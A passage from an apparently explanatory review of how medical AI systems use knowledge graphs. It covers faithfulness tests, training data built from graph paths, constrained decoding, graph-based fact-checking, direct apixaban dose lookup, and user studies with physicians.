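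Canedo found that irrelevant facts did no measurable harm as long as the right ones were present. Replacing every triple that the answer didn't need with one from another question, while keeping 50 triples in each prompt, changed the score by only 0.003. Anuyah and colleagues, however, blame irrelevant facts for much of the harm in their study. Both may be right, because a fact about a closely related disease is probably more distracting than one about an unrelated topic.

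Under the strict prompt, the models also had to list the triples they had used. On average, about 85% of the listed triples were in the subgraph. Making the models list their evidence before answering raised this share by about 3 points but lowered the answer score by 0.021. A list of triples is another form of stated reasoning, and a listed triple can be in the subgraph without having affected the answer.

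Du and colleagues tested the use of a graph more directly, with questions that required both a patient's results and a fact from PrimeKG. The model ranked the right candidate first out of five in 57.5% of cases, where guessing would give 20%. This fell to between 18.5% and 29.9% when the researchers deleted the one relation that held the answer, or replaced or shuffled the facts, so the model had clearly depended on that relation. But it followed PrimeKG's entries just as readily when data on doctors' prescribing contradicted them, so an error like the one about fondaparinux could easily end up in its answers.

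### When the graph only finds the passages

The path on the screen may also consist of facts the language model never received. In *Structure Over Scale*, Saouda, Bale and colleagues (2026) built a graph of causes and effects from medical text, with each link tied to the passages that support it. When someone asks a question, the software finds matching entries, follows the causal links to an outcome, and collects the passages that support those links. The language model receives only these passages, without the entity names, triples or paths from the graph.

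The researchers compared this with other ways of supplying the same material by having GPT-5.4-mini answer 2,062 medical questions. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Passages selected through the graph | 0.668 |
| Passages selected by similarity to the question | 0.608 |
| The whole collection of text | 0.505 |
| Only the graph's entities and links | 0.480 |

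Using the graph to select passages worked better than ordinary passage retrieval, but the graph was a poor substitute for the passages. Saouda and colleagues describe the graph as "a retrieval filter, not a reasoning substrate". One likely reason is that the links leave out details such as doses, exceptions and which patients a statement covers. The result might differ for a graph that stored those details, or for questions that a single triple can answer.

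The graph helped much more on 375 questions about epilepsy, most of which required several steps of reasoning. Passages selected through it scored about 0.61, compared with 0.40 for ordinary retrieval. The graph is also small enough for a specialist to read and correct, with 902 entities in the version that scored 0.668, although nobody had yet checked every link. But a causal path in such a system shows a doctor how the software found the passages, not how the model used them, even if the path matches a correct medical explanation step by step.

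### Exact weights for a graph's vectors

If the model receives a graph as vectors, even the researchers can't normally tell how much each entity contributed, because the graph network mixes every entity with its neighbours several times over. Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, replaced this network with one whose output is a simple sum:

output = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Each c is one entity's contribution, which depends on the entity's description and its distance from the other entities in the subgraph. The contributions add up to the output, so the researchers know each entity's share exactly and don't have to estimate it afterwards.

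When the system was asked which tablets or capsules act on a protein called MAPK1, three proteins out of about 200 entities accounted for roughly 60% of the total. But the language model did worse when Sade and colleagues gave it only the 25 entities with the largest shares for each question. Its first answer was right in 21.2% of cases instead of 29.3% for subgraphs that reached several steps out from the question, and in 25.7% instead of 28.5% for smaller subgraphs.

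Sade and colleagues think many of the discarded entities mattered because they connected the important ones, as a drug class connects a medicine to its target. The cut may also have removed some of the correct answers, since the question about MAPK1 asks for medicines and the three largest shares belonged to proteins. In either case, an entity's share of the graph network's output did not reliably indicate whether the language model needed it.

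The shares are exact only for the graph network. Another network then converts its output into vectors for the language model, which also reads the whole subgraph as text and could answer without using the vectors. The method was also less accurate on the larger subgraphs than the best ordinary graph network, which reached 34.1%. It would help show whether a mistake began in the graph network, but it can't show how the language model used the output.

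### What unchanged accuracy can mean

If a model does equally well without a graph, the path it displays may have had nothing to do with its answer. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that the model didn't use the graph. A model that learned the apixaban rule in training may still take the rule from the graph when it has one, and reach the same dose from its training when the graph is removed.

Changes can also cancel out, as in tests for bias. If adding the graph corrects as many answers as it makes wrong, accuracy stays the same. Researchers should therefore report how many individual answers changed, and compare this with how many change when prompts are rerun unchanged.

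As with a retrieved drug label, altering a fact in the graph is a better test of whether a model follows it than removing the fact. A hospital could store the apixaban rule as six triples and alter only the number of criteria a patient has to meet. The table shows the doses a model should give if it follows the graph.

| Criteria needed in the graph | Woman of 82 who meets two | Man of 70 who meets one |
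|---|---|---|
| 2 (the real rule) | 2.5 mg | 5 mg |
| 3 | 5 mg | 5 mg |
| 1 | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |

A model that answers from its weights would give her 2.5 mg and him 5 mg whatever the number in the triple. If her dose rises when the number is 3 and his falls when it is 1, consistently over repeated runs, the model depends on that triple. This wouldn't prove that the model followed the path in the order shown on the screen.

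If the doses don't change, the model may be relying on what it learned in training, or it may have rejected the altered rule as wrong. Testing it on an invented drug with a rule of the same form would help distinguish these explanations, because its training data would contain nothing about the drug. If it still got the doses wrong, it probably couldn't apply a two-of-three rule from triples. The hospital should make these changes in a separate copy of the graph, since a model that follows the graph would also follow a wrong number left in the live version.

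## Knowledge graphs used for training, checking and direct lookup

Altering a fact in a graph can show whether a model depends on that fact, but only if the model reads the graph when it answers. Developers also use graphs to write training examples, restrict what a model can write, check finished answers, and look up answers instead of leaving them to the model. A doctor can inspect different things depending on how developers use the graph.

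| Use of the graph | What a reader can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training examples | The examples and the paths behind them | How the trained model reaches a new answer |
| Having the model write a graph before it answers | The written graph and the documents it cites | Whether the answer depended on it |
| Allowing only paths that exist in the graph | A path made of real entries | Why the model chose that path, and whether its answer follows from it |
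| Checking a finished answer | Which claims the graph supports | Why the model made those claims |
| Looking up the answer | The patient's values, the rule and the result | How the model picked those values out of the text |

### Training examples built backwards from the answer

Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MedReason*, used PrimeKG to produce reasoning for models to learn from. They turned existing medical questions into training examples in five steps:

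1. GPT-4o lists the medical entities in the question and in its correct answer, and software matches them to entries in the graph.
2. Software finds the shortest paths from each entity in the question to each entity in the answer.
3. GPT-4o picks up to three relevant paths for each pair.
4. GPT-4o receives the question, the answer and the paths, and writes step-by-step reasoning.
5. GPT-4o answers the question again using only that reasoning, and the researchers discard the example if the answer is wrong.

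In one example, the path goes from difficulty walking to ataxia (poor coordination) to medulloblastoma (a brain tumour). Of 45,725 examples, 32,682 passed the last step.

The software can find these paths only because it already has the answer. A path shows that the graph connects the patient's symptoms to the right diagnosis, but ataxia has many other causes, and the graph probably has equally short paths to some of those. The prompt also told GPT-4o to use helpful paths "as if you discovered them yourself" and not to mention the answer it had received. If none of the paths seemed relevant, GPT-4o could ignore them and write its own reasoning, so a training example doesn't necessarily follow the graph. The final check may also be weak, because the reasoning ends with a conclusion that GPT-4o could often have copied from the answer it was given.

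Training on these examples raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on eight tests from 45.8% to 51.2%, and that of Mistral 7B from 36.1% to 44.7%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the graph. The same models averaged 49.9% and 42.1% when trained on an older set of about 20,000 examples that GPT-4o had written without a graph. The two sets differ in size and questions, and both models did slightly better on MedQA with the older one. A fairer comparison would use reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for the same questions without the paths.

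Doctors from seven specialties compared unlabelled explanations from the two sets, with more than 25 questions for each specialty. Doctors in every specialty preferred the MedReason explanations overall, and the gastroenterologists chose them every time. But the doctors were judging the training examples, not explanations a model writes after training.

One of the researchers' own cases shows that a model can give a correct answer with a faulty explanation. A 32-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes feels full early and vomits food she ate hours before, and the models had to choose the drug that would best improve her blood sugar. The model trained on MedReason correctly chose dapagliflozin, but its explanation put three drugs in the wrong class. It described semaglutide as blocking the GLP-1 receptor, which the drug activates. Another model chose the wrong drug but classified all three correctly.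 It also identified slow stomach emptying as the likely cause of her vomiting, which the MedReason model attributed to high blood sugar.

The MedReason model's explanation began with a list headed "Finding Reasoning Paths", although the model had no graph to search. A doctor could easily mistake this list for a record of a real search.

### Models that write their own graph

*MedJudgeRAG* (Seo, Cho and Kim, 2026) trained two small models to write a graph as part of each answer. Each model receives a question, four options and five retrieved documents. It writes out the relevant entities and relations, with the number of the document each came from. It then judges whether the evidence supports or contradicts each option, and chooses one.

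The researchers also had the trained models judge the options without using the graph. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on MedQA and on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions.

| Version of Llama | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no documents | 60.6% | 54.9% |
| Original model, with documents | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| Trained without graphs | 62.3% | 55.9% |
| Trained with graphs, writes one | 63.9% | 55.4% |
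| Trained with graphs, skips writing one | 66.9% | 57.3% |

Skipping the graph gave better results in 19 of 20 comparisons, which covered both models, both benchmarks and five training settings. One reason is that models that wrote a graph sometimes gave no valid answer, often because the graph was too long. For Llama on MedQA, this happened on average with about 32 of the 1,273 questions, which explains at most 2.5 points of the average 4.7-point gap.

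The model didn't need to write the graph to reach most of its correct answers, but the written graph probably did affect some answers. Averaged over the training settings, Llama got about 185 MedQA questions right only when it skipped the graph, and about 125 right only when it wrote one. Together these make up about a quarter of the questions, though some of the changes may be due to chance.

The graphs were more useful during training. Models that were trained with graphs but didn't write them when answering beat models trained without graphs in 18 of 20 comparisons. When training put more weight on reproducing the graph, fewer relations referred to entities missing from the graph, but answers were most accurate when training put no weight on reproducing it. A well-formed graph is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

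A hospital using this Llama model would lose about three points of MedQA accuracy by having it write out the graph for doctors to see. Without the graph, doctors could still read the model's verdict on each option. But those verdicts may cite relations that don't appear in its output, because the training examples cite relations by number.

### Allowing only paths that exist

Constrained decoding lets a model write only paths that are in the graph. In the version that *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) describes, software first collects all paths of up to two relations that start from the entities in the question. While the model writes a path, the software multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

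C = 1 if the token continues a stored path, 0 if it does not

If the graph doesn't link apixaban to asthma, the model cannot write a path saying that apixaban treats asthma.

This guarantees that the path exists in the graph, but the graph may contain false facts. It doesn't guarantee the answer either, because the model proposes one without the constraint once the path is complete. A second, unconstrained model reads ten of these paths with their proposed answers and gives the final answer. *Decoding on Graphs*, a similar method from 2024, lifts the constraint after each triple, so the text between triples can still contain errors.

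*Graph-constrained Reasoning* calls reasoning faithful if its path is in the graph. It reports that this was true for 100% of correct answers, which the constraint guarantees. When the researchers removed the constraint on one set of general-knowledge questions, the figure fell to 48.1% but accuracy hardly changed, so the system could evidently reach many of those answers without a valid path. On another set of questions, accuracy fell as well, so the constraint sometimes improves accuracy.

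The constraint can also hide a warning sign. A model has to choose among the permitted tokens even if it assigns all of them a very low probability. The doctor then sees a plausible-looking path, whereas an unconstrained model might have written something absurd that the doctor would notice.

For apixaban, the graph could contain the triple (dose rule A, has criterion, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more). A constrained model could write this correct triple for the 82-year-old woman and still wrongly explain that she needs the lower dose because of her kidneys, when her creatinine is only 1.2 mg/dL.

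### Checking whether the claims are true

Software can also compare a finished answer with a graph. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, built a program called FAITH for this. GPT-4o splits the answer into claims in the form of triples. The program matches their entities to the UMLS, finds the shortest path between them and calculates

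score = similarity of the relations ÷ cost of the path

The similarity measures how closely the relations along the path match the relation in the claim. The penalty is higher for long paths and for paths through very general entities. An answer's score is the average of its claims' scores, and a reader can see each claim's score and the path used to calculate it.

Twenty UK clinicians rated answers to 16 questions. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with FAITH's scores, compared with 0.08 for a standard measure of word overlap with a reference answer. The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in answers they considered flawed. FAITH found 59% of these claims, with a precision of 65%. It could still be useful for deciding which answers need review. Withholding GPT-4o's answers to the MedQA questions with the lowest FAITH scores raised its accuracy on the rest more than withholding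 the answers with the highest model uncertainty.

To test how much errors in the graph matter, the researchers deleted 20% of the links in the UMLS, deleted 20% of the entities, or added false links equal to 20% of the total. FAITH performed worse after they deleted entities or added false links. Deleting links alone may matter less because another path often connects the same two entities.

Claims about unknown entities are a more serious weakness. If FAITH can't match the entities in a claim, it labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the average. If an answer makes nine ordinary claims and one about a drug that the model invented, that last claim doesn't affect the score. Any such tool should therefore show how many claims it couldn't check.

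Zhou, Huang and colleagues call FAITH's explanations faithful if they agree with medical consensus, but this tests whether a claim is true, not why the model made it. Suppose the 82-year-old woman's creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL, and a model chooses the reduced dose from that value alone. If its explanation cites her age and weight, a good checker will approve both reasons, although neither affected the dose. If the explanation is instead that creatinine alone decides the dose, the checker should reject it, although it accurately describes what the model did.

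### Comparing a model's reasoning with a reference

Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLLMed*, compared whole lines of reasoning with a graph to help developers find a model's recurring mistakes. GPT-5-mini answered 530 diagnostic questions from MedQA and wrote its reasoning as paths between diseases and symptoms. The researchers built reference paths much as in MedReason, by searching another medical graph for the shortest routes from the patient's symptoms to the correct diagnosis. Their software then looks for three types of error:

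- **Missing:** the model leaves out an entity that leads to the correct diagnosis but not to the one it chose.
- **Relation:** the model moves between two entities that no route in the graph connects.
- **Branch:** the model moves from an entity that can lead to the correct diagnosis to one that can't.

One developer used the software to find that GPT-5-mini often failed to use fever properly and favoured infections when the right diagnosis was something else. He added to the prompt a few example questions in which similar symptoms had other causes, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.3%. Eight wrong answers that fitted the pattern became right. But a rise of 2.8 points is about 15 questions, so nearly half of the gain came from questions that didn't fit the pattern. He tested the new prompt on the same questions where he had found the pattern, and didn't compare it with a prompt containing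 unrelated examples. The gain therefore doesn't confirm his explanation of the errors.

The software can also mark sound reasoning as wrong, either because the reasoning takes a valid route other than the shortest one or because the graph is missing a link. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They asked for paths partly because ordinary written reasoning may be unfaithful, but a path that a model writes on request may be unfaithful too. Comparing the path with the reference can show where they differ, but not whether the model used that path to reach its diagnosis.

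### Looking up the dose directly

Direct lookup takes the decisive step away from the language model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, distinguish between showing a model part of a graph, which leaves the computation to the model, and having software do the computation. For apixaban in atrial fibrillation, a hospital could store the dose rule in a form that software can run:

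criteria met = [age ≥ 80] + [weight ≤ 60 kg] + [creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL]

dose = 2.5 mg twice a day if criteria met ≥ 2, otherwise 5 mg twice a day

Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The system would work as follows:

1. The language model finds the patient's condition, age, weight and creatinine in the doctor's question.
2. Software checks that the rule covers this condition and that the values are plausible.
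3. Software counts the criteria and returns the dose.
4. The language model words the reply.

For the 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg, the count is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the dose is 2.5 mg. For the 70-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, the count is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and the dose is 5 mg. The doctor can see the values, the thresholds and the count, and doesn't need experiments to find out whether they determined the dose. The software can also detect when a missing value wouldn't change the dose, as with the woman's creatinine, because she meets two criteria without it.

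The remaining risks are mostly in the steps the language model still performs. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre (µmol/L), and 1.2 mg/dL is about 106 µmol/L. If the model passed on 106 as if it were mg/dL, the software would count the criterion as met. This woman's dose wouldn't change, but an 82-year-old who weighs 75 kg would get half the dose she needs. A limit on plausible values would catch this mistake. It wouldn't catch a weight of 58 kg taken from another patient's letter, although the doctor would at least see that weight on the screen.

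The model could also get the dose right but give the wrong reason for it in the reply, such as "because of her kidneys". To prevent this, the software should insert the dose and the criteria itself and let the model write only the text around them.

Someone has to prepare a fixed query in advance, whereas a more flexible system lets the language model write its own. *GraphRAFT* (2025) uses constrained decoding to keep such queries within the entities and relations in the graph. This helps ensure that the query runs, but the query may still be wrong. For example, a query that wrongly reduced the apixaban dose for anyone who met at least one criterion would still run. Liu and colleagues describe a test in which writing code made GPT-4o less accurate on small graphs and more accurate on large ones. The researchers who ran the test suggested that GPT-4o had made mistakes in extracting the graph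 from the question or in writing the code. For a common task like dosing apixaban, a fixed query that a pharmacist has reviewed is safer.

Direct lookup can only answer questions whose answers can be written as rules. A doctor can't use the dose rule to decide whether a woman who has fallen three times this month should take apixaban at all. That depends on her risks of stroke and bleeding, and on which worries her more. The rule also leaves out the label's separate instructions for patients who take certain interacting drugs. When a question goes beyond the stored rules, the system should make clear that the language model is answering by itself. Otherwise the doctor may trust the model's answer as much as one from the lookup.

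### Doctors and developers working with displayed graphs

*DIAGLINK* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that shows doctors a graph alongside suggested diagnoses. A language model interviews the patient and proposes possible diseases. Software adds diseases from PrimeKG that are closely connected to the patient's symptoms, and the model ranks them all. The doctor sees the top three diseases and a graph of their symptoms, their drugs, and the paths that link them to the patient's history.

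Twelve physicians used the system with twelve people playing patients, each with a set case. Consultations averaged 7.8 minutes, compared with 18.6 with a simpler system, and the physicians rated their workload at 6.8 instead of 12.5 on a 20-point scale. The patients were also more satisfied, but they never saw the graph or the suggested diagnoses. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 7 with the simpler system, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

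These results can't show what the graph contributed, because the simpler system also had a graph viewer and a chatbot based on the same language model. Physicians using it had to conduct the interview themselves, which probably explains much of the time saved.

The study did measure whether physicians trusted the right suggestions. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the 17 correct diagnoses 81 on average and the 19 incorrect ones 30. However, the screen also displayed the system's own estimate of how likely each diagnosis was, which averaged 67 for correct diagnoses and 36 for incorrect ones. Physicians could therefore have detected errors fairly well by following these estimates and ignoring the graph.

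The researchers also tried withholding the suggestions until the physician gave explicit confirmation. The first diagnosis was then correct in 10 cases instead of 9, and they concluded that the suggestions had no noticeable anchoring effect, where physicians stick too closely to what they see first. Twelve cases are far too few to establish this. In the only case where a physician using the full system listed no acceptable diagnosis, the physician's three diagnoses were the same as the system's. The patient had lung scarring caused by nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic. She had mentioned taking an antibiotic every night but couldn't remember its name, and the system recommended finding out which drug it was.

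The evaluation of VeriLLMed relied even more on users' opinions. Six AI researchers and students tried the software and then gave interviews. They liked how it compared wrong reasoning with the reference paths, but the evaluation didn't measure how many errors they found or missed.

To test directly whether physicians catch errors, researchers could base some of the advice on a known mistake in the graph, such as PrimeKG's wrong contraindication for fondaparinux. They could then show the graph to only half of the physicians and compare how often each group accepts right and wrong advice.
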